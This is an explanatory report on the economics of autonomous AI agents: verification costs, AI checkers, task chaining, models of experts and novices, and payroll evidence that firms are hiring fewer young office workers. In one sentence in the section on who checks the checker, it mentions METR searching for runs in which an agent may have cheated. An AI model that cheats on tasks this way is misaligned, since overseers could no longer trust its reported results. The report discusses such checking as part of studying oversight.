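| Pure tacit | No | No | Choosing which young scientist to back |

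As agents improve, they can do more tasks cheaply. If they can cheaply do 70 of 100 tasks and people can afford to check only 40, there is a gap of 30. If agents improve to 90 tasks and checking gets no cheaper, the gap grows to 50. Catalini and colleagues call this the measurability gap, and argue that firms will often use agents for these tasks without checking the work.

Their reasoning is that the firm keeps the savings while other people bear much of the harm. If an unnoticed failure in the earlier one-hour task does $300 of damage, a 10% failure rate with nobody checking causes $30 of damage per task on average. The full cost is then $32, compared with $12.70 with 10 minutes of checking. But if the firm pays only $50 of the damage from each failure, its own cost without checking is $7, so it saves money by not checking. Laws that made it pay for all the damage would make checking the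 cheaper choice.

The supply of checkers may also shrink. People learn to recognise bad work partly by doing routine work themselves, and if agents take over that work, firms have less reason to employ beginners. If a profession has 30,000 experienced members, with 1,000 retiring and 1,000 beginners joining each year, halving the intake would still leave 25,000 members after ten years. The shortage would therefore develop slowly and take just as long to repair. Meanwhile, the remaining experts may hand their judgment to the machines by writing it down or labelling examples, much as workers do in the model by Farboodi and colleagues. Catalini and colleagues suggest that simulated practice with AI could replace some of the lost experience.

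None of this has been properly tested. Catalini and colleagues describe their predictions as testable, but their model is theoretical and does not estimate how fast verification costs are falling in any industry. They cite a finding that young workers' employment fell in occupations exposed to AI, which fits the first step of the argument about beginners but is not evidence of a later shortage of checkers.

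### Who checks the checker?

The assumption that people have to do the checking is the most questionable one, because in some work they already don't. Automatic tests can show whether a program gives the right output, and proof-checking software can verify a mathematical argument line by line. METR uses language models and keyword searches to help find runs in which an agent may have cheated, and people then review those runs. OpenAI's agents check training runs, which is supervision that researchers used to do.

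Machines are less useful as checkers where there is no agreed test for a good answer. In METR's November update, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Catalini and colleagues add that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI that did the work and so miss its mistakes.

The table uses the same one-hour task to show how much that matters. A second AI costs $1 and flags suspicious results, including 5% of the correct ones. A person spends 10 minutes on each flagged result and redoes the failures. An unnoticed failure again causes $300 of damage, of which the firm pays $50.

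| Method | Cost before damage | Cost with all damage | Cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks | $2.00 | $32.00 | $7.00 |
| A person checks everything | $12.67 | $12.67 | $12.67 |
| Second AI catches 9 failures in 10 | $7.50 | $10.50 | $8.00 |
| Second AI catches 5 failures in 10 | $5.63 | $20.63 | $8.13 |

A good AI checker costs less than a person here when the total includes all the damage from missed failures. A poor one looks cheaper before that damage is included, because nobody pays to redo the failures it misses. A manager who looks only at the first column, which leaves out the damage, would choose the wrong checker or none.

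Checking can therefore require little human labor without becoming fully automatic. In the third row, people look at 13.5% of the results, so one person can oversee far more work, just as a robotaxi company's remote staff can help many cars if few of them get stuck. The model's distinction between cheap execution and expensive verification probably holds best for work whose quality takes long experience to judge or a long time to show.

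### What the remaining human steps are worth

If people keep only a few steps of a job, those steps can become more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, use an idea named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. One bad part can ruin the whole product, so the qualities of the steps multiply:

value of output = value of a perfect product × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

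Each q is the quality of one step, between 0 and 1. Suppose a report with four steps would be worth $1,000 if it were perfect, and an analyst has eight hours to do it. Two hours on a step gives a quality of 0.8, and four hours gives 0.9. If the analyst does all four steps, at two hours each, the report is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × $1,000, or about $410. If machines do two steps at a quality of 0.9, the analyst can spend four hours on each of the others, and the report is worth about $656. Raising the quality of one of the analyst's steps by another 0.1 would then add $73, compared with $51 when the analyst did all four.

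Automating a step can help even when the machine does it worse than the analyst. With two machine steps at 0.75, the report is worth about $456, because the analyst can use the time saved to improve the other steps. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure measures overstate job losses when they add up tasks one at a time, since automating some steps can raise a worker's income from the others. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks in its own research that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of people's effort and become the bottleneck.

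The argument depends on machines being unable to do at least one step well. If they could do all four steps at 0.9, the report would still be worth $656 with no analyst at all, and nobody would pay an analyst more than the machines cost. Pay also depends on how many people can do the two remaining steps. If every displaced colleague could do them, competition for the work would hold down pay, and most of the extra $246 would go to the employer or its customers. If customers want no more reports than before, an employer whose analysts now work faster will need fewer of them.

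*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason why human steps may not last. When machines do several consecutive steps, a person can check the result once at the end instead of after each step, but errors build up along the chain. As an illustration, six steps of 20 minutes each cost $80 in wages if a person does them all and $2 if an agent does. Checking each step takes 5 minutes, and a person redoes only the steps that failed. A single check at the end takes 10 minutes, but any failure means redoing all six steps.

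| Failure rate per step | Cost with a check after each step | Cost with one check at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $26.00 | $29.86 |
| 2% | $23.60 | $17.80 |

If agents fail at 5% of steps, about a quarter of six-step chains contain an error, and checking every step is the better choice. At 2%, about a ninth do, and a single check is cheaper. A modest gain in reliability can therefore remove five of the six checks at once, even if earlier improvements saved very little.

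A person in the middle of a chain of automated steps splits it in two and adds another handover. The firm may therefore automate that person's step even if the machine does it worse. Demirer and colleagues found that AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring ones. Their evidence covers AI use in general, not only systems that work alone, and neighbouring steps may suit AI for the same reasons. But if avoiding handovers is part of the explanation, a task that machines do badly is less likely to be automated at the end of a process, where somebody has to check the result anyway, than between two steps that machines already do.

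## Who gains when a system works alone instead of advising people?

An AI agent that works alone and passes only the hard cases to an expert lets that expert cover far more work, but it also competes with the beginners who used to do the easy cases. If the same AI only gave advice, those beginners might gain the most from it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) compares the two uses in a mathematical model of office work.

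### Workers and solvers

People in the model differ only in knowledge, z, which runs from 0 to 1. Their work is to solve problems whose difficulty is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and they can solve any problem no harder than their own z. A solved problem is worth 1 and an unsolved one is worth nothing, so someone with z = 0.6 who works alone solves 60% of problems and earns 0.6 on average.

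People can do better in a firm. Workers attempt the problems and pass the ones they cannot solve to a more knowledgeable colleague, the solver. Each request takes up a share h of the solver's time, even if the solver doesn't know the answer either. A worker with knowledge z gets stuck on a share 1 − z of problems, so one solver can support a team of

n(z) = 1 ÷ (h × (1 − z))

If h is 1/2, a solver can support two workers who know nothing, or eight who can solve three quarters of their problems. A team whose solver has knowledge s solves a share s of its problems. Competition between firms leaves no profit, so the solver receives whatever remains after the workers have been paid:

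solver's wage = n(z) × (s − worker's wage)

The paper's main example has h = 1/2 and knowledge spread evenly across the population. Without AI, people with knowledge below some level c become workers and those above it become solvers. Solvers have 1 − c units of time in total, and workers need ½ × (c − c²/2) units of it. These amounts are equal when c is 3 − √5, or about 0.764, so about 76% of people are workers and 24% are solvers. The best workers work with the best solvers.

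Two conditions determine pay. In this example, a solver's pay rises by exactly as much as the knowledge of the workers on the team. (Extra knowledge pays a solver n times over, because it helps the whole team, but solvers' knowledge rises only 1/n as fast as that of the workers they are matched with.) Workers' knowledge runs from 0 to 0.764, so the best solver earns 0.764 more than the weakest. The other condition is that a person exactly at the dividing line must earn the same in either role. As a worker, this person would join a team of about 8.5 under the best solver, so their wage x satisfies

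x = 1 − (x + 0.764) ÷ 8.47

which gives x = 0.814. The best solver therefore earns 1.58. At the bottom, two people who know nothing work under a solver with knowledge 0.764. Together they produce 1.53, the solver takes 0.81, and each worker gets about 0.36.

### An AI that works alone

Now add an AI with a single level of knowledge, z_AI, that can do anything a person of that level can do. One unit of computing power does the work of one person. There is more computing power than people could ever supervise, so some of the AIs work alone and each produces z_AI on average. That sets the rent for a unit of computing power, and the wages of people who work with AI or alone follow from it:

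person working alone: wage = z

worker with an AI as solver: wage = z_AI × (1 − 1/n(z))

person who supervises AIs: wage = n(z_AI) × (z − z_AI)

For the most knowledgeable person, the last formula reduces to 1/h, which is 2.0 here whatever the AI's level. A better AI gets stuck less often, so an expert can supervise more AIs (3.5 at level 0.425 and 13.3 at level 0.85), but the expert also adds less to each.

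Start with an AI at 0.425, which is about as good as an average worker. The best solvers leave their human teams to supervise AIs, and less knowledgeable people replace them. To find the new dividing line c, note that workers below 0.425 now need 0.167 of solvers' time, so the solvers who help people run from c to c + 0.167. The best of them must earn as much with people as with AIs:

c + 0.425 = 3.48 × (c + 0.167 − 0.425)

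This gives c = 0.533. Nearly half the population are now solvers, and those between 0.425 and 0.533 work alone. The two people who know nothing now have a solver with knowledge 0.533. The team produces 1.07, of which the solver keeps 0.53 and each worker gets about 0.27, a quarter less than before. The workers' share of the team's output rises from 47% to 50%, but this doesn't make up for the weaker help.

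Ide and Talamàs write that everybody above 0.48 gains in this case, but their formulas give a threshold of about 0.61. A person at 0.5, for example, earned 0.62 before and earns 0.50 working alone afterwards.

An AI at 0.85 is better than the weakest third or so of the former solvers and can do their job. Two people who know nothing can rent it as their solver for 0.85. Together they produce 1.70, so after rent they take home about 0.43 each, more than before AI. The people who lose are now in the upper middle, between about 0.63 and 0.95. Someone at 0.85 used to earn 1.00 because solvers were scarce, but now earns 0.85, the rent of an equally capable AI.

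### The same AI as an adviser

Ide and Talamàs then assume that the AI can only be a solver. There are too few human workers to advise, so some computing power is idle and the rent on computing power falls to zero. Two people who know nothing, advised by an AI at 0.425, produce 0.85 and keep all of it, or about 0.43 each. With an AI at 0.85, they get 0.85 each. Beginners gain because the AI no longer competes with them for problems to work on and its advice is free.

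Experts lose some of their market. If the adviser's knowledge level is 0.85, everyone below about 0.73 stops asking people for help. The share of the population working as solvers falls from 24% to less than 2%, and the most knowledgeable person's wage falls from 1.58 to about 1.24.

The table gives the results for all the cases. Average pay and output per person follow from the same formulas, assuming three units of computing power per person.

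| Case | Pay of least knowledgeable | Pay of most knowledgeable | Average pay | Output per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Works alone, level 0.425 | 0.27 | 2.00 | 0.76 | 2.04 |
| Works alone, level 0.85 | 0.43 | 2.00 | 0.71 | 3.26 |
| Only advises, level 0.425 | 0.43 | 1.56 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Only advises, level 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.24 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Output is always higher with autonomy because every unit of computing power can produce something by itself, while a system that only advises produces nothing unless a person does the work. But most of the extra output goes to whoever owns the computers. In the third row, they receive 2.55 of the 3.26.

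Ide and Talamàs conclude that rules limiting autonomy would reduce output but increase equality. The column for average pay complicates this a little, because workers as a group earn more if the weaker AI works alone, but with the stronger AI they earn more if it only advises. The stronger AI leaves experts little to add when it works alone, while as a free adviser it lifts almost everybody to 0.85.

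### When supervision gets cheaper

The time a request takes, h, is the closest thing in the model to the cost of supervision, although it covers help given to people as well as to AIs. If h fell from 1/2 to 1/4, each solver could help twice as many people, and without AI the least knowledgeable would earn 0.64 and the most knowledgeable 1.82. An autonomous AI at 0.425 would then cut the bottom wage by 45%, to 0.35, and more than double the top wage, to 4.0. When h was 1/2, the same AI cut the bottom wage by 25% and raised the top wage by 27%.

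When requests for help take less time, an AI also needs more knowledge to match a solver. The knowledge level that divides workers from solvers before AI rises from 0.76 to 0.88, so an AI at 0.85 now has the knowledge of a worker. That AI leaves the least knowledgeable people slightly worse off, whereas with slower requests it raised their pay by a fifth. Ide and Talamàs similarly conclude that the same autonomous AI may push people into supervising in a rich country, where communication is good and people know more, and out of supervising in a poorer one.

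### Where the model could mislead

Workers in the model, human or AI, always know when they are stuck. Real agents often return a wrong answer with no warning, so checking their work takes a lot of time. If experts had to check every result instead of only the failures, and each check still took half a unit of time, they could supervise only two AIs. With AIs at 0.85, the best expert would add 0.15 to each and earn 0.30 from supervising, much less than the 1.0 from working alone. With AIs at 0.425, supervising would earn the expert 1.15. So most of the experts' gain depends on agents passing on the cases they can't solve.

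Knowledge is also a single scale in the model, so a person below the AI's level can never solve a problem that the AI can't. But METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at some tasks and always failed at others that took people about as long, so real systems may fail at problems that a less knowledgeable person could solve. If so, people with modest knowledge could still be useful to an agent, and the model overstates their losses.

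Ide and Talamàs assume that there is only one AI and that its level of knowledge is fixed. They defend the first assumption by showing that if several AIs need similar amounts of computing power, firms use only the best, because whoever runs it can pay the most for computers. A weaker AI survives only if it is much cheaper to run. This is plausible for general AI models, but it also means that a new release can change everyone's position at once. In their model, a person with knowledge 0.8 earns 0.89 before AI. When an autonomous AI arrives with knowledge 0.425, this person supervises several copies of it and earns 1.30. When the AI improves to 0.85, they become a worker and earn 0.82. A study of pay after the first release would count this person as a winner and miss the later loss.

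The model also holds people's knowledge fixed, so nobody in it learns on the job. Ide and Talamàs mention a 2022 survey by the legal software company Litera of more than 200 lawyers who work on mergers. Many worried that tools for routine work such as document review were taking away the tasks junior lawyers learn from, though most agreed that the tools freed juniors for harder work. If fewer beginners became experts, the shortage of checkers that Catalini and colleagues warn of would also leave experts better paid in the long run than they are in the model.

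### When there is not enough work

The most important assumption for jobs is that there are always more problems than people and computers can attempt. This guarantees that nobody is unemployed, because even someone who solves very few problems adds something by attempting one that would otherwise go unattempted.

In an extension, Ide and Talamàs assume there is more computing power than work for it to do. Everyone who knows less than the AI then becomes unemployed. The AI is free to run and more likely to solve any problem they could be given, so hiring them is not worthwhile at any wage. If people's knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1, 42.5% of them would lose their jobs to an AI with a knowledge level of 0.425, and 85% to one at 0.85. People who know more than the AI keep working on the problems it cannot solve.

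Garicano (2025), who introduced the original model of workers and solvers, examines who earns the income when computing power is free in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*. If systems can work alone and problems to solve are scarce, the income goes to whoever controls the problems, such as a firm with a fixed list of customers. If every task still needs a person to make a judgment or take responsibility, human time is scarce. Everybody then works, all the income goes to labour, and wages become more equal.

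Garicano's example is radiology. By 2017, AI systems outperformed radiologists on some tests, but in 2025 demand for radiologists and their pay were at record highs. In practice, varied cases and legal liability kept a person involved in each scan. The example fits the argument, although radiology could also have grown for reasons unrelated to autonomy.

He also argues that firms can create more work. Let C be the cost of turning a vague need into a task that an AI can attempt, which includes specifying it, supplying the data and verifying the result. If C is less than the AI's expected output, firms keep creating tasks until computing power is scarce again:

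rent of computing power = z_AI − C

With an AI at 0.85 and C at 0.30, the rent is 0.55, and people are still worth paying because they save computing time. If C is 0.90, nobody creates new tasks and the unemployment result returns. Verification is part of C, so cheaper verification protects jobs here by making more work worth doing. This effect is different from the one on experts' pay, and both can happen together.

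Computing power still has a price, so the economy as a whole is not in the state that Ide and Talamàs describe. A single line of work could get there much sooner if its workload is limited. An insurer, for instance, receives roughly the same number of claims however cheaply it can handle them. IESE Business School, where Ide and Talamàs work, gives the example of a healthcare industry with enough computing power for AI to screen every medical issue.

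### What studies of advisory and autonomous systems have found

The best-known evidence on advisory systems fits the model. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large American company that gave them an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies, and the human agents decided what to send. Less experienced and less skilled agents became much more productive, while experienced ones changed little. However, the study's result concerns productivity, and the model's predictions are about pay. Novices may handle more conversations without earning more, particularly if the company then needs fewer of them.

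Other studies have found that AI helps the most knowledgeable people most. Berger and colleagues (2024) found that after the release of ChatGPT, American employers advertised fewer low-level office jobs and more executive ones. Ide and Talamàs suggest in a 2025 presentation that the two sets of studies disagree because they looked at different kinds of AI, one that helps with hard problems and one that takes over routine work. They propose measuring a system's autonomy, or "Action Quotient", as well as its ability.

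The proposal is reasonable, but it depends on sorting the studies after seeing their results. The job-advert evidence also fits it awkwardly, because ChatGPT at the time mostly answered questions and left the work to the person asking. Employers may have been reacting to what they expected AI to do, or to something else. Payroll data that show fewer young workers in occupations exposed to AI have the same weakness, since exposure includes both advisory and autonomous systems.

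### Does it take an expert to direct an agent?

In the model, people gain from an autonomous AI by supervising it, and those who know more gain more. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) offers a partial test. It covers about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people directed Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it, so the study covers agents working with a person closely involved.

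Claude read each transcript and rated how much the user seemed to know about the task. An accountant who had never programmed but knew exactly which rules a script had to enforce would count as an expert. Anthropic then compared sessions of the same kind, value, subject and month among users with similar jobs.

| | Novice | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Actions Claude took per instruction | 5 | 12 (experts) |
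| Sessions with verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| Sessions with at least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Troubled sessions that failed with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

Verified success means that Claude judged the session successful and found hard evidence, such as passing tests or a user who confirmed the result.

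These findings agree with the model that knowledge makes an agent more productive, but they differ on how much each addition of knowledge helps. In the model, each extra bit of knowledge above the AI's level is worth the same to someone who supervises AIs, whereas Anthropic found that most of the improvement comes between the novice and intermediate levels. If that holds in other work, the gains from autonomous systems would go to a wide group of competent people, and a small elite would have less of an advantage over them.

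There are reasons to be cautious about these findings. The same model judged expertise and success from the same transcript, so a user who gave clear instructions might look like an expert partly because the session went well. Anthropic couldn't see whether anybody used the finished work. It also left out sessions that run without a person taking part, which make up a substantial share of use and are the closest to full autonomy.

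Coding ability mattered little. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Managers did slightly better than software workers, perhaps because they are used to giving instructions or because they more often say when they are satisfied.

### Which part of the job disappears

A single scale of knowledge cannot capture that last result, because knowing how to code and knowing what the code should do are different skills. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, also divide jobs into tasks, but they ask how much expertise each task needs. The effect on pay depends on which tasks machines take over.

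An insurance clerk might type in claims and also judge the disputed ones. If software takes over the typing, only the judgment remains. Fewer people qualify for that work, so its pay rises, although the insurer probably needs fewer clerks. If software takes over the judgment instead, anyone who can type qualifies. Pay falls, and employment may rise because more people can do the job and clerks cost less to hire. Knowing what share of the job will be automated is therefore not enough to predict whether pay will rise or fall.

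Autor and Thompson tested this on four decades of changes in American occupations. Wages rose and employment fell in occupations where automation removed the less expert tasks, and the opposite happened where it removed the expert ones. For example, accounting clerks and inventory clerks both lost routine tasks to computers, but accounting clerks became fewer and better paid, while inventory clerks became more numerous and worse paid. These results cover all kinds of automation, most of it older than AI agents.

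The two theories fit together fairly well. An autonomous system that closes the simple cases and passes on the difficult ones removes the inexpert part of a support job, so people who can handle difficult cases gain and beginners lose the work they were hired to do. An advisory system that tells a beginner what an expert would say makes expertise less scarce, so the beginner gains and the expert may lose. The pattern can reverse if an agent does the difficult analysis itself and leaves a person to collect signatures, which would push pay down however autonomous the agent is.

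Writing code used to be the expert part of programming. Agents now do most of it, so the theory predicts lower pay for people whose main skill is writing code and more competition from outsiders. The small gap Anthropic found between software workers and everyone else is consistent with easier entry, but the study has no data on pay. Understanding the problem still separates good sessions from bad ones. If later agents could supply that understanding too, the advantage of experienced users should shrink, and Anthropic names falling returns to expertise as the change to look for.

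## Have autonomous systems cost people jobs so far?

Autonomous systems have replaced workers at some companies, but U.S. national figures do not show mass job loss. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported in *The Employment Situation* that the unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier. Among people aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree, who do much of the office work that AI is good at, the rate fell from 2.9% to 2.4%.

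The job market is weaker than those rates suggest. Unemployment figures count only jobless people who are looking for work, and the share of people aged 16 and over who were working or looking for work fell from 62.5% to 61.8% during the year. About 120,000 fewer people were in work than a year earlier, according to the household survey. In a separate survey of employers, payrolls grew by an average of 67,000 a month over the previous year, then fell by 6,000 in November. National totals also reveal little about particular groups of workers, and most of the evidence that AI has affected jobs concerns people in their early twenties.

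### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ over 26 million Americans. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month at a fixed set of ADP's client firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using GPT-4's ratings of how far language models could automate each occupation's tasks. These ratings cover AI tools of any kind, so the main results are about AI in general, not only systems that act alone.

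Employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that there is no sign of widespread job loss.

The youngest workers did worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs in 2022, there were 89 in 2026, but there would have been 110 if those jobs had kept pace with the rest:

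shortfall = 1 − (89 ÷ 110) = 19%

By the same calculation, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable shortfall. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

Firms opened this gap mainly by hiring fewer young people. Since 2022, hiring has slowed and fewer people have left their jobs, across all ages and levels of exposure. Among young workers, departures fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed, the opposite of what a wave of layoffs would produce. These firms are behaving like the manager who loses six of thirty support staff in an ordinary year and doesn't replace them. However, a 2026 study of unemployment insurance claims in California, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, found signs of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

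Base pay has hardly changed in exposed jobs relative to others, either for new recruits or for people who stayed with their employer. The records leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations. They also don't cover people these firms did not hire. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, followed new graduates by subject. Initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among graduates of the most exposed subjects, and earnings fell by 13%, partly because graduates moved to lower-paying sectors. So pay may stay steady in exposed occupations while falling for people who expected to enter them.

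### How much of the gap is due to AI?

AI may not have caused the fall in young people's employment in exposed jobs, since these jobs differ from others in many ways. For example, they employ more graduates, and more of their work can be done at home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore recalculated the gap between the most and least exposed groups while allowing for some of these differences. They used a slightly different sample for this, made up of firms that ADP has observed since 2018.

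| What the estimate allows for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Exposure only | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Working from home | 15 points |
| Share of college graduates in the occupation | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points, not statistically significant |

Interest rates therefore explain almost none of the gap, and remote work explains a little. Adjusting for education halves it, from 18 points to 9, and how to treat education is the hardest question in this study. Language models are good at what people learn from textbooks and written procedures, which is also what colleges teach. If AI reduces demand for that knowledge, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect, and 18 points is the better estimate. If graduates had other problems, such as schooling disrupted by the pandemic, 9 points is better. The data can't show which is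 right, because no occupation in the least exposed group has more than 35% graduates. But among occupations with few graduates, young people's employment still fell in the most exposed and grew in the least exposed, so education is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The timing is also a problem, because part of the decline came before ChatGPT existed. Early in the pandemic, employment of young people in exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations. It peaked in mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30 points, and the first 13 points of that fall only reversed the earlier rise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a return to normal would have stopped in late 2022, whereas the decline continued for more than three years after that. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on 2018 and 2019 being a good guide to what normal would have been in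 2026.

The size of the gap also depends on the data. The American Community Survey, a large government survey, puts the gap between the most and least exposed young workers at 2 points between 2022 and 2024, which is not statistically different from zero. ADP's records put it at 13 points over the same period. Both show a gap of more than 20 points in professional services, information and finance, and they differ mostly in education, health and public administration. Revisions to the survey's population estimates account for some of the difference. ADP's sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Young people who find work at small firms may be missing from it, so the 19% should not be applied to the whole economy.

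*You're (not) Hired*, a 2026 working paper from the Census Bureau, reports a similar result using government data that match employees to employers. It compares industries within each state. In the most exposed fifth of these industry and state combinations, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mostly because firms hired fewer of them. However, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* notes that some of these trends may have begun before ChatGPT. It also mentions research that found no overall effect of AI on employment, and a study with data up to 2024 that found employment grew in more exposed sectors.

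In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of their own work, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen report that estimates comparing jobs within the same firm have become more sensitive to technical choices since they improved their data processing. They don't regard any single study as definitive. It seems fairly safe to conclude that large firms have hired fewer young people into office jobs exposed to AI, but how many of those jobs AI removed is much less certain.

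### Why graduate unemployment hasn't jumped

If firms are hiring fewer young people, more graduates might be out of work. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for this in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. They studied people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who were no longer studying. They focused on June to August 2026 because new graduates look for work in those months, when this group's unemployment rate is usually almost two percentage points higher than during the rest of the year. They also thought 2026 might be the first year in which workplaces used AI widely enough for an effect to show.

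Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike in summer 2026 compared with the previous four summers. It also did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without a degree. Fairlie and Wu then also counted people who wanted a job but had not recently looked for one. This raised the unemployment rate by nearly two points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. The summer 2026 results do not support the fear of Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, that graduates could face their highest unemployment in years even without a recession.

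The payroll study could still be right, because people who don't get office jobs may find other work. Suppose that out of 100 young people, 50 work in exposed jobs, 44 work in other jobs and six are unemployed. Employers then hire fewer junior office staff, and six people who would have taken those jobs work in shops or hospitals instead. Only 44 people now work in exposed jobs, but the number unemployed is still six.

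| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed jobs | 50 | 44 |
| Other jobs | 44 | 50 |
| Unemployed | 6 | 6 |

Unemployment hasn't changed, so a study like Fairlie and Wu's would find no effect. The payroll calculation would give a shortfall of 23%, although exposed jobs fell by only 12%, because the people who moved also enlarged the comparison group. This distortion is probably modest in the real data, since young people's employment in less exposed jobs grew at about the same rate as older people's, but it is still a reason to look at the 11% fall as well as the 19% shortfall.

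Some recent graduates do seem to be moving into jobs that don't need a degree. Their share has risen slightly over three years, according to Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures in the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*. Other graduates may have gone back to university. They would not be counted in either study, because Fairlie and Wu leave out people who are still enrolled and the payroll records cover only people with full-time jobs.

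The two studies also measure change from different starting points. The 19% shortfall has accumulated since November 2022. Fairlie and Wu compare summer 2026 with the four summers before it, some of which would already reflect any damage from slower hiring. Their method detects a sudden jump well but would easily miss a gradual increase. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, puts unemployment among new graduates at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, which looks more like a gradual increase.

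Comparing graduates with young people who have no degree could also hide an effect. The payroll study found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, such as clerical work. If AI has hurt both groups, the difference between them may stay the same.

Household surveys are also imprecise for small groups. If a survey reached 1,000 recent graduates and found 7% of them unemployed, the margin of error would be about 1.6 points either way, and about 2.2 points for the change between two such surveys. Surveys could therefore show no significant rise even if unemployment had risen enough to matter a lot to the people affected.

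Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was related to how easily people could do an occupation's work from home. According to McKinsey Quarterly, economists at the New York Fed attribute much of the increase in young graduates' unemployment to remote work, because novices are harder to train at a distance. Remote work is the main alternative to AI as an explanation, and the evidence conflicts. A 2026 study of online professional profiles and job adverts found that AI exposure mattered much less after allowing for remote work, while the payroll gap shrank only from 18 to 15 points. The two may also work together, since firms that adopted remote work were more likely to adopt generative AI later.

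### The missing white-collar jobs

A much larger figure came in November 2026 from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a report by the Burning Glass Institute, which researches jobs and skills, and the nonprofit RAISE US. According to the summary in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have had if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

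The fall of 700,000 is a count, but the figure of 1.5 million missing jobs depends on a projection of white-collar employment without AI. If the projected growth rate after 2019 were a quarter of a percentage point a year lower, the projected total for 2026 would fall by almost 600,000, which would shrink the 1.5 million by more than a third. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of heavy pandemic hiring may also have contributed.

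Job adverts are consistent with the payroll study's finding that the missing workers were mostly never hired. In the year to June 2026, the share of adverts for entry-level posts in industries that use a lot of AI was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. The share barely changed in the economy as a whole. The drop is fairly small, and an advert is not a hire, but this evidence comes from a different source than payroll records.

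RAISE US has an interest in the subject, but no obvious bias in either direction. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US began with more than $500 million to help workers move into new careers, and that its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. A large estimate of job losses would help justify its work, but some of its partners sell the technology.

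### Did the systems act alone?

None of the results so far separates autonomous systems from advisory ones. Another part of the payroll study comes closest. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude as automation, in which the AI replaces a person's work on a task, or augmentation, in which it complements that work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these classifications to estimate which occupations use AI mainly for automation and which mainly for augmentation.

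Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell in occupations where automation was common. For this group, employment growth was about 10 points lower in an occupation one standard deviation above the average for automation (higher than roughly five in six others). The effect was about 4 points for people aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for the oldest workers. Young workers saw no such fall where augmentation was common, and for people aged 41 to 49 augmentation was associated with slightly faster growth, of about 2 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider this their most direct evidence on how AI might be affecting jobs, since interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce the same pattern.

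But a person may still check the result of automation in this sense before using it, so it is not the same as autonomy. The main results also use a March 2025 data release that covers only Anthropic's consumer app. Later releases add the service businesses use to build Claude into their own software, where fully autonomous use is more likely. The automation result is similar with those data, at about 8 points for the youngest workers.

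Of the 19% shortfall, 15 percentage points had appeared by July 2025, when few firms could hand long office tasks to an AI agent. In October 2025, 99.9% of uninterrupted runs in Claude Code were still shorter than 25 minutes. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, has argued that until December 2025 AI wasn't good enough to do the jobs that firms were cutting. He invests in technology companies, but his claim fits what is known about agents.

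The shortfall also hasn't grown faster since agents improved. It widened by about half a point a month between November 2022 and July 2025, and by about 0.4 points a month in the following 11 months. So AI agents are unlikely to have caused most of it. Simpler autonomous systems, such as support chatbots, may have caused some, and firms may have stopped hiring because they expected agents to arrive. If agents begin to replace junior staff in large numbers, the shortfall should widen faster.

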